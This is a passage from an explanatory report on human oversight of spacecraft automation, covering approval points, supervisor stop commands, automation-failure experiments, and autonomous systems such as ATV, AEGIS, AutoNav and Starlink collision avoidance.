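Alternatively, a conventional planner can make the plan and a language model can explain it. *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (2026) applies this idea to the science stops of VIPER, a NASA rover designed to look for ice on the Moon. The rover has to avoid slopes and areas without radio contact. The planner uses maps of the depth of stable ice and probabilities for the rover's speed, which depend on the direction of the sun. The language model then explains the path to users who don't know how the planner works.

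An explanation could help a reviewer understand a proposal, but it isn't an independent check. A fluent explanation might make a bad plan easier to approve, so the reviewer should also be able to see the maps and probabilities.

### Orbital Express and the removal of approval points

Missions can start with many approvals and drop them as the team gains experience. Orbital Express is an early example. DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched it in March 2007 to test whether one spacecraft could service another without astronauts. The servicing vehicle, ASTRO, pumped fuel to a client satellite called NEXTSat and used a robotic arm to move a battery and a computer between them. ASTRO also released NEXTSat, flew away, came back and captured it again.

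In the early demonstrations, ASTRO paused at set points until the ground sent an "authority to proceed". A controller might approve opening a valve, then check the pressures before approving the next step. As the demonstrations succeeded, the team removed these pauses, and in later demonstrations ASTRO ran whole sequences without stopping for approval.

In May 2007, during a demonstration with the two spacecraft apart, a computer that processed data from ASTRO's navigation sensors failed. ASTRO broke off the demonstration and moved away by itself, and the spacecraft drifted kilometres apart. Controllers needed about eight days to work around the fault and bring them back together. An extra approval point probably wouldn't have prevented the failure. Waiting for approval to retreat could have made the situation worse, since two spacecraft flying close together can collide before anyone on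 the ground understands the problem. People took a much larger part again during the recovery, so the number of approvals doesn't have to fall steadily over a mission.

A record of success can justify removing an approval point, but short records prove little. If a procedure has worked *n* times without a failure, and the runs are independent and similar, the highest failure rate still compatible with that record at the usual 95% level is

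*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After two clean runs, as with the AI-planned drives, *p* is 78%. It falls to 26% after ten and 3% after 100. Few space missions repeat anything 100 times, so most of the evidence has to come from simulations, ground tests and an understanding of how the procedure can fail. The team also has to restart the count after a significant software change.

### Routine assent and alert overload

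The Orbital Express team removed its approval points deliberately, but approval can also lose its value unintentionally. A controller who has approved 300 sound burns has good reason to expect the next one to be sound, and may check it less carefully. Chiodo and colleagues expect this to be a particular danger where the person can only say "proceed" or "halt". Supervisors who only watch have a related problem with attention.

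The German credit-rating company SCHUFA is a legal example. A person could make the final decision after seeing the company's automated score, but the courts treated that person as having no meaningful part in it. For a spacecraft, one way to give reviewers a meaningful part is to ask for their own estimate of the burn before they see the software's. This takes longer, so it suits a few serious decisions better than hundreds of minor ones.

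Operators routinely dismiss large numbers of collision warnings, which is the counterpart of routine assent. People often claim that 99% of collision predictions are false alerts, usually without defining "false". The ESA counts given earlier for a mission like Swarm suggest one possible origin for this figure. If one or two of 300 close approaches a year led to a manoeuvre, more than 99% ended without one. But only 80 to 90% of the ten or so that ESA considered critical ended without a manoeuvre, so the percentage depends heavily on which warnings one counts.

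A warning can be correct even if it doesn't lead to a burn, because it only gives a probability. At ESA's alert level, a collision risk of 1 in 10,000, a satellite will almost always escape even if nobody acts. An analyst who dismissed every warning would therefore seem to be right for years. But an operator with 1,000 satellites, each receiving ten such warnings a year, would lose about one satellite a year by ignoring them.

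Calling these warnings false may encourage people to ignore them. It would be more useful to tell analysts how the risk has changed since the last message and when they have to decide. They could then leave most cases until better tracking data arrive and concentrate on the few that need a decision that day.

### Beresheet and harmful human commands

People can also damage a spacecraft by intervening. On 11 April 2019, one of the Israeli lander Beresheet's two inertial measurement units stopped working during its descent to the Moon. These units measure acceleration and rotation, which the lander needed to track its speed and orientation. Controllers sent a command to restart the failed unit.

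SpaceIL, the non-profit behind the mission, later concluded that this command had started a chain of faults. The computer briefly lost data from the working unit as well and restarted several times, and the main engine shut down. By the time the engine fired again, the lander was too low and moving too fast to avoid a crash.

The engineers sent the command to restore a backup. The lander might have landed safely on the unit that still worked, although nobody can be sure. The design was also partly at fault, because the brief loss of data that the command triggered shouldn't have been able to stop an engine during a landing.

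No software had proposed the command, so a rule that people must approve the software's proposals wouldn't have stopped it. Commands from people need an independent check too. A command reaches the Moon quickly, but nobody can run a proper simulation in the middle of a descent, so teams have to do this work beforehand. They can rehearse the loss of each important sensor, decide whether to restart it or leave it alone, and write a short list of the only commands that controllers may send during the landing.

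### What people with spaceflight experience would delegate

A small survey gives some idea of how much authority future crews would give AI. For *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions*, a doctoral dissertation at Colorado State University, Anderson (2026) invited a specialised group of 123 people, and 25 responded. Most had experience as astronauts or analog astronauts, who live in simulated missions on Earth. Respondents made choices about AI in four operational scenarios and answered further questions, some open-ended.

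None of the 25 favoured fully autonomous decision-making. They consistently preferred AI as an "assistant" under human supervision, although the autonomy they would accept varied with the scenario. They tolerated very little risk in life support and navigation, but more in scientific experiments. They insisted more strongly on near-perfect reliability as scenarios became more severe. They also considered it essential that people could override the AI at any time.

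The sample is too small for precise percentages. Even if the 25 were a random selection from the 123, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. If 12 of the 123 favoured full autonomy, a random sample of 25 would miss all of them about 6% of the time. The respondents also volunteered, so they may have stronger views about AI than those who didn't answer. The survey measured what people say they want, which may differ from what they would do when tired, busy or months from home.

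Their preferences are also hard to satisfy for the functions they worry about most. If a cabin starts losing air while the crew is asleep, the software has to close a valve before anyone can approve it. An override would still be useful afterwards, as long as someone on board understands what the software did. All respondents wanted to help develop and train the AI systems they would use, which would be one way to gain that understanding before the flight.

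## Supervising with the power to stop the system: human on the loop

The people in Anderson's survey wanted to be able to override the AI at any time. Providing an override is easier than using it in time, because a person on the loop has to notice a problem unprompted, often after hours in which nothing went wrong, and stop the system before it does harm.

### What a supervisor needs

For the button to be useful, the supervisor needs:

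- current information, at least some of it from sensors that the supervised software doesn't use
- a sign of trouble that they can recognise without first working out the cause, such as a vehicle crossing a line on a screen
- a stop command that still works when the supervised software has crashed
- enough time to notice, decide and act, as in the time test for a veto.

Human-factors researchers call a person's grasp of what is going on "situation awareness". Smith and colleagues divide it into perceiving something, understanding what it means for the task and predicting what will happen next. A display can show a controller that the pressure in a fuel tank is rising without showing whether it will reach the limit in a minute or tomorrow, which the controller also needs to know.

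The supervisor can stop a failure only if all of these conditions hold. If each held in 90% of failures, independently of the others, the supervisor would stop only about two failures in three. Stopping the system must also leave the spacecraft in a safe state.

### How crews supervised the Automated Transfer Vehicle

The Automated Transfer Vehicle (ATV) was an uncrewed European cargo ship of about 20 tonnes that made five flights to the International Space Station between 2008 and 2014. It approached and docked by itself, but because a collision could have severely damaged the station, both the station's crew and the controllers in Toulouse could stop the approach.

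According to ESA's *Astronaut's role in mission control*, the crew began to receive ATV's telemetry when it was 40 to 50 km away. For the last half hour, from about 250 metres, they also watched it on a video screen, because they could not see it directly from any window. An alignment device on ATV's nose helped them judge its position and orientation. The crew followed far fewer measurements than the controllers in Toulouse, mainly ATV's position relative to the station, but they could check these independently.

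The crew also had a simple test for trouble, which was whether ATV had strayed outside an imaginary funnel leading to the docking port. If it had, they could send it away without knowing whether a thruster had stuck or a sensor had failed.

The crew's 16-button panel offered four ways to interrupt the approach:

| Command | What ATV did |
|---|---|
| HOLD | Stopped and kept its position |
| RETREAT | Backed away to the previous waypoint |
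| ESCAPE | Flew to a safe distance |
| ABORT | Also flew to a safe distance, but with separate software and hardware |

If something failed while ATV was more than 20 metres away, the crew's main job was to tell controllers in Toulouse, who had more data and still had time to use it. Within 20 metres, the crew could send ATV away themselves if it left its corridor or its safety system had a problem. ATV moved at about 7 centimetres a second at this stage, so the last 20 metres took nearly five minutes. A fixed boundary is useful whenever two groups can stop the same vehicle, because each might otherwise wait for the other.

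The flight director in Toulouse could interrupt the approach even if the crew saw nothing wrong. Although the approach was supervised, controllers needed the crew's authorisation before commanding the last few metres.

ABORT was for a complete failure of the main computers or piloting hardware. It activated the Monitoring and Safing Unit, a backup computer described in ESA's *New state of the art software will safeguard ATV rendezvous* (2006). During the approach, this unit compared ATV's position and the main computer's performance with stored data. If it detected a critical failure, it cut off the normal control system, steered ATV onto a safe path and then turned the ship towards the Sun so that the solar panels kept producing power. The unit could do all this without human input, but the crew and the controllers in Toulouse could also order an abort.

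The unit had its own computers, software, batteries, sensors and thrusters. It shared only the propellant with the main system, so a leak in the wrong place could in principle have disabled both. Its software had 15,000 of the vehicle's about one million lines of code. ESA kept the software small so that it could be tested thoroughly. It was the only software on board in Category A, the most critical class. A separate contractor checked the code, and engineers ran stress tests solely to try to break it.

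The first ATV docked on 3 April 2008 without anyone needing these commands. That is good evidence that the automatic system works, but it is little help in judging whether the crew would have caught a failure.

### Progress M-34 and the missing radar

On 25 June 1997, the seven-tonne supply ship Progress M-34 hit the Russian space station Mir while Mir's commander, Vasili Tsibliyev, was steering it by remote control from inside the station. He was controlling the ship manually rather than supervising it, but he lacked much of what a supervisor needs.

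Progress ships normally docked automatically, using a Ukrainian radar system called Kurs. NASA's *Mir-Progress Collision* explains that Kurs had become too expensive for Russia, so mission control wanted to replace it with a manual system, TORU. In a long-range test on 4 March 1997, Tsibliyev lost the television picture he was steering by. *collision in space*, an analysis of the human factors in the accident, reports that he couldn't see the camera image on his monitor, while the Los Angeles Times' *Fellowship Forged in Mir’s Crucible* says that the picture vanished only in the final few seconds. He steered clear with the help of sightings through the windows, and the crew's guesses of the miss distance ranged from 30 to 200 metres.

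One suspected cause was interference from the Kurs radar, so controllers switched the radar off for the next test. This also removed Tsibliyev's readings of distance and speed. He took over when Progress was 6 km away and closing at an estimated 6.5 metres a second, instead of the planned 5.

He now had to judge the speed from the size of Mir on his screen. An object's apparent width is inversely proportional to its distance, so at distance *r* and closing speed *v* the image grows each second by a fraction of about

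*v* / *r*

At a distance of 6 km and a closing speed of 6.5 metres a second, the image of Mir grows by about 0.1% a second. At 250 metres and 5 metres a second, it grows by 2% a second. The image therefore seems almost still for most of the approach and grows quickly only when little distance is left. Michael Foale, the American on board, recalled that Tsibliyev saw "an image that didn't change in size very fast", according to NASA. Mir also looked much like the clouds behind it.

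According to *Collision in Space*, a person can at best detect a change in speed of about 5% from such cues. Progress was 30% too fast, so Tsibliyev might have noticed with a clear picture. But the screen had poor contrast, and he had to keep tilting the ship to hold Mir in view, which made sideways drift hard to see.

He began continuous braking at about 250 metres, roughly a minute before the collision, and Progress struck at about 3 metres a second. If the braking was steady, it slowed the ship by *a* = 0.04 metres a second every second, from a speed of about 5.3. To stop, Progress would have needed a distance of

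*v*² / 2*a*

or roughly 370 metres. On these rough figures, Tsibliyev braked about 20 seconds too late. In simulations after the accident, many other manoeuvres avoided the station, and so did no manoeuvre at all.

The impact punctured the Spektr module. The crew had an estimated 28 minutes before falling pressure would have forced them to leave Mir. They closed Spektr's hatch after about 11 minutes, partly because one of them had seen through a window which module the ship hit.

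Ryumin (1997), presenting the findings of Energia, the company responsible for Mir, blamed the accident mainly on the commander's errors and failure to follow procedures. This finding doesn't rule out a badly designed test, and Energia had an interest in the outcome. When other cosmonauts tried a similar approach in a simulator, some missed the docking port and some hit the station. The only one who braked successfully had partly ignored the instructions. Many of these simulations made the ship harder to control than it really was, so they don't prove that Tsibliyev wasn't at fault, but they suggest that a better pilot wouldn't have been enough to prevent the accident.

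He was also tired, with two days of rest in four months, and mission control had told him to save fuel, which discouraged him from braking early.

| What the person needed | ATV | Progress M-34 |
|---|---|---|
| Current information | Video and position data for the crew, fuller telemetry in Toulouse | A television picture, with the radar off |
| A recognisable sign of trouble | ATV leaves its funnel | Mir's image grows slightly too fast |
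| An independent way to stop | A separate computer with its own thrusters | The same remote control he was steering with |
| Enough time | Nearly five minutes for the last 20 metres | About a minute after he noticed |

### Taking over from failed automation

The crew monitoring ATV only had to press a button to send it away. In most laboratory experiments on automation failure, participants have to do the task themselves when the software fails. That is harder, so the results apply best to systems that need a person to take over.

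In *Automated fault-management in a simulated spaceflight micro-world* (2002), Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues tested three levels of help with faults in a simulated system that controlled a spacecraft's air. At the low level, a computerised guide helped participants find the fault. At the medium level, the software diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. At the high level, it also carried out the repair, subject to the operator's approval or veto. The support failed completely in 10% of trials.

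While the support worked, participants diagnosed faults faster and more accurately, with less effort. When it failed, fault identification slowed more at the medium level than at the high one, which the researchers hadn't expected. Lorenz and colleagues also tracked which information the participants looked at. Those at the high level didn't have to carry out repairs, and they used some of the time they saved to examine the faults. The researchers think more automation can help people do this, provided the display makes the relevant information easy to find. Their high level covers both approval and veto, so designers can't use the result to choose between the two.

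Li, Wickens and colleagues (2014) came to a different conclusion about robotic arms. They asked 36 participants to play payload specialists and fly a simulated arm to its targets. Software helped to varying degrees by recommending camera views and controlling the arm's path. In some runs, the path control or a separate hazard-avoidance function failed. The more of the task the software handled, the better people performed and the lower their workload, as long as it worked. When it failed, performance suffered severely. Li and colleagues prefer a medium level of automation, but Lorenz's participants did worse after a failure at that level than at the high level.

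The two results conflict less than they seem to, because "medium" is relative to each experiment. The tasks also differ in pace. Cabin air usually changes slowly, which leaves time to investigate, whereas a moving arm can hit something within seconds. Pace may explain the different results, but neither experiment tested this.

A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments, including the robotic arm study, which was then unpublished. It ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated and checked whether the results followed the same order. A value of +1 means that the measure rose with every increase in automation, and −1 means that it fell with every increase.

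| Measure | Experiments | Average rank correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after taking over from failed automation | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation tends to help while it works but make recovery harder when it fails. Five of the nine takeover experiments showed this pattern, three found no clear link, and one tended toward the opposite. Rank correlations don't measure the size of an effect, so a correlation of −0.34 could reflect a delay of two seconds or two minutes.

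The meta-analysis found a much stronger pattern where software went from analysing a situation to choosing the action. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlations were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for takeover. But only two of the six seem to have measured takeover, so the −0.90 figure, the most striking in the analysis, has the least evidence behind it. It is still sensible to let people choose some actions themselves if they may have to take over later. The analysis does not support a general rule that medium automation is best, because each increase in automation seemed to bring some extra risk.

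### What students can show about trained crews

Jamieson and Skraaning object that these experiments can't support conclusions about complex workplaces. Most took place in laboratories, and only four of the 18 used participants who weren't students. One of those four tested military personnel on a task unrelated to their expertise.

This is a serious objection to using the numbers, but a weaker one to the general direction of the results. People who haven't chosen an action probably know less about why it was necessary, and training doesn't obviously change that. The three experiments that used experts showed no clear difference from the rest, although three is too few to rule one out.

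Astronauts and flight controllers could do better or worse than the participants in the laboratory experiments. They know their systems far better than a student who has practised for an afternoon, and they rehearse failures, whereas none of the 18 experiments included automation failures in participants' training. But a student whose software fails in one trial out of ten has more reason to stay alert than a controller who may supervise a satellite for years without a serious fault.

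Drivers of partly automated cars are a closer match in one respect, since they also spend long periods watching a system that usually works. The evidence about them isn't clear either. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more with the automation on, and some found about the same workload as in manual driving.

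Skills may last longer than expected. Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000) trained 25 people on a complex automated task and retested 17 of them eight months later, without practice in between. Performance generally didn't decline, although when faults were complex, people focused more on the main control task and less on everything else. The eight people who didn't return might have done worse. Tsibliyev had last used a TORU simulator four months before the collision, and the approach he faced differed from the usual one in several ways. Tests of a familiar task may be a poor guide to performance in a situation like that.

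### When a stop button adds risk

Smith, Mott and Williams interviewed five space-robotics professionals for *Robot, Take the Joystick*. One said their company let people abort its robot's operations to increase trust in the system, but admitted that an abort at the wrong time could put the whole operation at higher risk. The same person expected customers to want to feel they could take back control, even where this did not improve safety. Another interviewee feared that operators might take control and use up all the propellant.

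These are opinions, not measurements of how supervisors behave. Most of the five were engineers who had become managers, and only one had operated spacecraft. But the abort example describes a real design choice and shows why a team should define when not to press the button. ATV's crew had such a rule for distances beyond 20 metres.

Smith and colleagues suggest that software should also check people's decisions, particularly when those people are under stress or the software has better information. For example, a display could warn the operator that stopping now would leave the robot drifting towards the satellite it is repairing. The operator should be able to overrule the warning quickly, because otherwise it adds another possible point of failure.

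### One person and many satellites

A controller who supervises many satellites has less attention for each. Durrett reports Cunio's example of fan out, one operator with ten camera drones, but neither gives a measured ratio for satellites.

A simple calculation shows why such ratios can mislead. Suppose each satellite raises an alert every six hours on average, and a controller needs 10 minutes to examine one. In theory, one person could handle 36 satellites. But suppose also that a veto has to leave within 12 minutes of the alert, so an alert can wait only 2 minutes before the controller starts on it. If alerts come at random and the controller takes them in order, the share that gets attention in time is

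(1 − *ρ*) *e*^(*λt*)

where *λ* is the number of alerts per minute, *ρ* the share of the time the controller is busy, and *t* the spare time, which must not exceed the 10 minutes an examination takes.

| Satellites per controller | Share of time busy | Alerts that miss the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 4.5% |
| 4 | 11% | 9% |
| 18 | 50% | 45% |

In this invented example, a controller with 18 satellites has half the shift free but still responds too late to nearly half the alerts. A longer deadline would help most, though sorting alerts by urgency or sharing them among several controllers would also help. Without such changes, a number of satellites per controller that looks manageable in a staffing plan can leave people out of the loop for many individual decisions.

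### Small crews far from Earth

A crew far from Earth has to supervise its spacecraft without real-time help from the ground. Frank (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes how NASA tested this in a simulated spacecraft, with communication delays ranging from 1.2 seconds to 300 seconds, the longest representing Mars. The scenarios included routine work, system failures and medical emergencies. The workload of both the crew and the controllers generally rose with the delay. Software that helped with planning and fault management reduced the workload and made coordination easier.

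Astronauts also tried this on the space station. Over seven months, they managed a water-quality analyser and a set of non-critical laptops on 22 occasions, doing work that ground controllers normally do. Software monitored the analyser's data continuously and could detect 70 faults. With its help, the crew managed the analyser successfully 88% of the time.

Failing about one time in eight may be acceptable for a water analyser that can wait a day, but it would be far too often for cabin pressure. The figure covers the crew and the software together, so it doesn't show which of them made the mistakes.

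In another demonstration on the station, an astronaut could start up an experiment rack with a single action. The software then sent 59 commands and monitored 236 pieces of data, work that would otherwise take three flight controllers. Nobody can follow that much data in detail while doing something else, so the astronaut can supervise it only through a summary. What the designers include in that summary largely determines which faults a person could catch.

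Frank doubts that a small crew can take over all the work of the ground teams. The vehicle will therefore have to make more decisions without anyone watching, and mission planners should choose which ones deliberately, before a tired crew starts ignoring some of them.

### Testing supervisors with injected faults

A team can find out whether its supervisors would stop a failing system by making the system fail in rehearsal. Testing the stop command is only part of such a rehearsal. ESA's *Jules Verne demonstrates flawless Collision Avoidance Manoeuvre* (2008) reports that controllers tested the first ATV's independent collision-avoidance manoeuvre in orbit five days after launch. Later, with ATV 11 metres from the station, the crew sent the RETREAT command, which moved it back to 19 metres, and then ESCAPE. ESA's *Jules Verne* describes an earlier plan to simulate a major malfunction at 20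 metres and have the crew or controllers in Toulouse order an abort.

These were valuable tests of the commands. But the crew sent RETREAT because controllers had told them to, so the exercise couldn't show whether they would have noticed a fault by themselves. A test of the supervisor should work differently:

1. List the failures that a person is supposed to catch, including quiet ones such as a frozen display or a position estimate that drifts slowly.
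2. Inject them into a realistic simulator without warning, during long sessions in which most runs have no fault. Some should come late in a shift or while the supervisor is dealing with another alert.
3. Include healthy runs that look odd, to see how often people stop a system that is working.
4. Record separately when the first sign appears, when the supervisor notices it, when they send the command and when the vehicle responds.
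5. Repeat the test after months without practice and after any change to the software or display.

A supervisor's slowest responses in rehearsal are more informative than the average. Suppose a vehicle would hit the station 90 seconds after the first visible sign of a fault, and an escape takes 15 seconds to work, so the supervisor has 75 seconds to order it. If the supervisor takes 35 seconds in nine rehearsals and 100 in a tenth, the average is under 42 seconds, but in one rehearsal out of ten the vehicle would have hit the station.

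A few rehearsals can reveal a bad design, but showing that a design is good takes many more. A team would need 59 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that its supervisors miss fewer than one fault in 20, by the formula used earlier for removing approval points. Few teams will run that many for each kind of fault, so they should concentrate their rehearsals on failures that no automatic system would catch.

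Telling supervisors to pay more attention is unlikely to stop them missing faults for long. A team can usually do more by adding an independent measurement, drawing a clear limit on the display or slowing the vehicle down. Switching the radar back on would have given Tsibliyev his distance and speed, and the team could have learned how much he needed those readings by running the simulations before the test.

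## Letting the system act alone within limits: human out of the loop

People on Earth cannot supervise a Mars entry, however much they rehearse, because the landing is over before a command could arrive. People were also out of the loop when NASA's DART spacecraft flew in 2005, but that was a design choice. Its designers could have let people supervise it, because signals take only milliseconds to reach low Earth orbit, but they gave it no way to receive commands.

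### Physics or choice

To tell the two cases apart, a team can ask what the mission would lose if the system waited for an answer.

| System | What waiting for a person would cost | Why people are out of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| A Mars lander during entry | The lander | Physics |
| Dynamic Targeting, which aims a satellite's camera between clouds | The picture, because the satellite passes its target within 90 seconds | Physics, in practice |
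| AEGIS, which picks rocks for a Mars rover to study | Some hours of observation, or a day | Choice, for scientific return |
| AutoNav, which steers a Mars rover | Distance covered | Choice, for speed |
| Starlink's collision avoidance | The pay of several hundred analysts | Choice, for cost and speed |
| DART | Part of a 24-hour mission | Choice, to demonstrate autonomy |

When physical limits make human control impossible, the team should focus on testing the system. If operators leave people out of the loop by choice, they should be able to explain the benefit and check periodically that it still exists. They can also keep a slower form of control, such as a command that ends a rover's drive early.

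### Limits that people set beforehand

Take the Mars orbiter from the earlier examples, which may correct its orbit while it is behind the planet. Its operating limits might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Kind of limit | What the mission team decides |
|---|---|
| Goal | Keep the orbit within 2 km of the planned one |
| Forbidden actions | No burn that brings the lowest point of the orbit below 250 km |
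| Resource budget | At most two burns a day, each using at most 150 g of propellant |
| Expiry | The permission lapses after eight days unless the team renews it |

The budget and the expiry time work together. If the software may spend *b* a day and the permission lasts *E* days, the most it can waste is

*b* × *E*

or 2.4 kg here. That holds even if the radio fails and nobody can withdraw the permission. A team that can afford to lose only 1 kg could shorten the permission to three days, but then a four-day loss of contact would end the corrections just when the orbiter most needs to look after itself. The team therefore has to decide what happens when the permission lapses, and "nothing" is only a good answer if the orbit is stable.

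Goals need to be defined as carefully as prohibitions, because software can meet a goal in a way nobody wanted. After the system has acted, people read the logs and adjust the limits. To tell whether a decision was sound or just lucky, they need a log that records the sensor readings, the options the software rejected and the limits that applied, as well as the engine burns.

### AEGIS: choosing rocks on Mars

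Curiosity and Perseverance carry lasers that turn specks of rock into glowing plasma, whose light reveals what the rock is made of. Scientists normally choose the rocks from the rover's pictures. But commands usually go up once per Martian day, so after a drive the rover may spend hours at a place nobody on Earth has seen yet. The AEGIS software uses those hours to choose targets itself. It takes a stereo picture, traces the outlines of rocks, discards unsuitable ones, ranks the rest and points the instrument at the best. It finds the outlines with conventional edge detection rather than machine learning.

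*AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for the SuperCam Instrument on the Mars 2020 Perseverance* (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2024) describes every kind of limit in the orbiter's table except a propellant budget. Scientists set the goal by specifying the size, brightness, shape and distance they prefer in a target. The software must not fire the laser at the rover or point the instrument near the Sun, which could damage the instrument. AEGIS rejects targets that would break these rules, and the rover's flight software checks every command again. A target also expires if the rover drives or moves its arm before the measurement, because the safety check no longer holds.

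According to JPL, AEGIS had selected 293 targets on Perseverance by 11 May 2026 without triggering the second check, the rover's protections. By the formula used earlier for removing approval points, the failure rate could still be as high as 1% per target, which is a good reason to keep both checks.

AEGIS had selected 596 targets on Curiosity by the same date. In its first year there, it hit the kind of material scientists wanted more than 93% of the time, compared with the roughly 24% JPL expected from pointing the laser blind. Blind pointing is the right comparison for those hours, since no scientist could have chosen a target, but beating it is little evidence that AEGIS chooses as well as a geologist would. The average number of laser shots per Martian day rose 22%, from 255 to 311, though JPL gives the increase as 25%.

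On Perseverance, the science team came to depend on AEGIS. During an 83-day stretch in 2024, the rover team used it in 45 of 48 plans, and it chose 56 of the 112 targets measured.

AEGIS's mistakes have done little harm. The default profile favours light-coloured bedrock, and where that is scarce, AEGIS sometimes picks light-coloured soil. Once, a drive ended on a slope with the camera facing west and the Sun in the picture, and AEGIS found nothing it could use. The team could not have intervened at the time, but they noticed the problem in the log afterwards and prevented a repeat by pointing the camera away from the west for the following drives.

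### AutoNav: driving on Mars

Engineers plan Perseverance's activities for each day, and the rover then drives by itself. Its navigation software looks up to 15 metres ahead, picks a path without obstacles and steers the wheels, according to NASA. People decide where the rover should go and can mark areas it must not enter.

Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars*, report that AutoNav evaluated 88% of the 17.7 km Perseverance drove in its first Martian year. The previous record for distance evaluated autonomously was 2.4 km, set by the rover Opportunity over 14 years. AutoNav's share has since passed 90%. In its first year and a half, Perseverance once drove almost 700 metres without anyone reviewing its progress.

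JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA's Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* reports that the rover crossed a boulder field about half a kilometre wide in about a third of the time earlier rovers would have needed. Part of that gain comes from better computers, so the comparison doesn't show how much comes from leaving people out. Still, the distances Perseverance has driven are hard to explain without AutoNav. According to JPL's *NASA's HiRISE Captures Perseverance Marking a Milestone on Mars* (2026), it completed a marathon, 42.195 km, on 14 June 2026, after five years and four months. Opportunity took about 11 years to cover the same distance.

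If AutoNav finds no safe path, the rover can stop and wait for people to decide how it should drive, which puts a human back in the loop.

### Dynamic Targeting: 90 seconds to aim a camera

Clouds block optical satellite cameras' view of the ground up to two-thirds of the time. In July 2025, JPL and two companies tested software that avoids them on CogniSAT-6, a satellite the size of a briefcase. According to JPL's *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter* (2025), the satellite tilts forward by 40 to 50 degrees and photographs the ground about 500 km ahead. A machine-learning model finds the clouds in the image, and planning software chooses where to point the camera while the satellite tilts back.

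All this takes 60 to 90 seconds. The satellite spends most of that time turning, which leaves about six seconds for the analysis. Even a person with a live link couldn't usefully approve the result.

The learned component has very little freedom. *Dynamic Targeting on CogniSAT-6* (Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2025) describes software that averages the cloud cover along the flight path, finds the clearest strip and looks up the matching roll angle in a table that people computed on the ground. The table also allows for the Earth's rotation, which can shift the target by more than 40 km in 90 seconds. If the network mistakes snow for cloud, the satellite takes a worse picture, but it can't turn to an angle that isn't in the table. Such a table is probably the strongest operating limit available when the sensible actions can be listed in advance, because engineers can check every entry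 without understanding the network.

In the tests, the camera's colour bands didn't line up at such a steep angle, so the team switched to a classifier that uses a single band. The satellite had made eight test runs by the end of August. JPL and Chien and colleagues report that the sequence worked but give no figure for how much cloud it avoided.

### Starlink: a thousand manoeuvres a day

SpaceX's Starlink satellites decide autonomously when to manoeuvre to avoid a collision. In its half-yearly report to the US Federal Communications Commission, SpaceX (2026) counts 65,137 avoidance manoeuvres by its first-generation satellites and 142,015 by its second generation between December 2025 and May 2026. The total is 207,152, or one every 76 seconds on average. If an analyst spent two hours on each, as in the earlier workload estimate, SpaceX would need about 285 analysts on shift every day,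 not counting work on alerts that lead to no manoeuvre.

The number has grown quickly. Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025) gives 50,666 for the half-year to November 2024 and 144,404 for the following half-year. *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* puts the total for the latest full year at over 355,000, more than three times the 2024 figure.

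These counts are a poor measure of danger because they depend on SpaceX's threshold as well as on traffic. A Starlink satellite manoeuvres when the probability of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, while the usual industry threshold is 1 in 10,000. SpaceX also applies criteria based on distance. If each of the 207,152 manoeuvres had responded to a risk exactly at SpaceX's threshold, skipping them all would have caused about 0.06 collisions. If the average risk had been 1 in 10,000, it would have caused about 20. The real number is presumably between the two, but the report doesn't give it.

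Such a low threshold is practical only with people out of the loop. It makes sense for SpaceX if small manoeuvres use little propellant, but each one changes an orbit that other operators have to predict.

SpaceX reports 22 cases in which a satellite failed to reduce the risk as intended:

| Reason | Cases |
|---|---|
| Inconsistent radar tracking of the other object | 12 |
| A newly launched object that nobody had screened properly | 5 |
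| An outage at Space-Track, the US site that distributes collision warnings | 3 |
| A manoeuvring satellite whose operator gave poor position data or none | 2 |

That is about one failure for every 9,400 manoeuvres, and SpaceX attributes none of the failures to its own software. The company compiled the list itself and can only count the cases it knows about, but the list is believable. An onboard computer can decide faster than a person, but it needs the same outside data.

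### Aeolus and the unread message

Acting alone is riskier when the other object can also move. On 28 August 2019, SpaceX told ESA that it had no plans to move a Starlink satellite that had about a 1 in 50,000 chance of hitting ESA's wind-measuring satellite Aeolus. New tracking then raised the risk to about 1 in 600, far above ESA's threshold. SpaceX's on-call operator never saw the later messages, and the company blamed a bug in its paging system. On 2 September, half an orbit before the closest approach, ESA fired Aeolus's thrusters to avoid the Starlink satellite without knowing what SpaceX would do.

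The two operators had no rule for who should move, and email was a weak substitute for one. No flight software had failed, and more automation on both satellites could have made things worse, because they might have maneuvered into each other.

SpaceX now describes an arrangement called "time-domain deconfliction" for satellites that pass through its orbits. The other operator is responsible for manoeuvring until shortly before the encounter, when SpaceX becomes responsible. If the first manoeuvre doesn't happen or isn't enough, the Starlink satellite can still move. Neither side has to answer an email for this to work, but each has to know the other's planned path. SpaceX complains that many operators, especially Chinese and Russian ones, share neither their satellites' predicted positions nor contact details.

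### Remote Agent and the engine that stayed on

Engineers first gave a spacecraft this kind of autonomy in May 1999, in the Remote Agent experiment on NASA's Deep Space 1 probe. Controllers sent the software goals instead of a command sequence. One part planned how to meet them, a second carried out the plan, and a third diagnosed faults by comparing the spacecraft's behaviour with a model. Remote Agent handled several simulated faults, including a thruster valve stuck shut.

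On the second day, Remote Agent failed to switch off the ion engine as its plan required. Controllers saw this in the telemetry and stopped the experiment. The cause was a deadlock, in which two parts of a program each wait for the other. One part had checked for an update, found none and paused until the other notified it. The notification had arrived between the check and the pause, so the first part never resumed.

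The timing was so unlikely that ground tests had never produced it. The team judged that it probably wouldn't happen again in a short run, left the code unchanged and completed the remaining objectives three days later.

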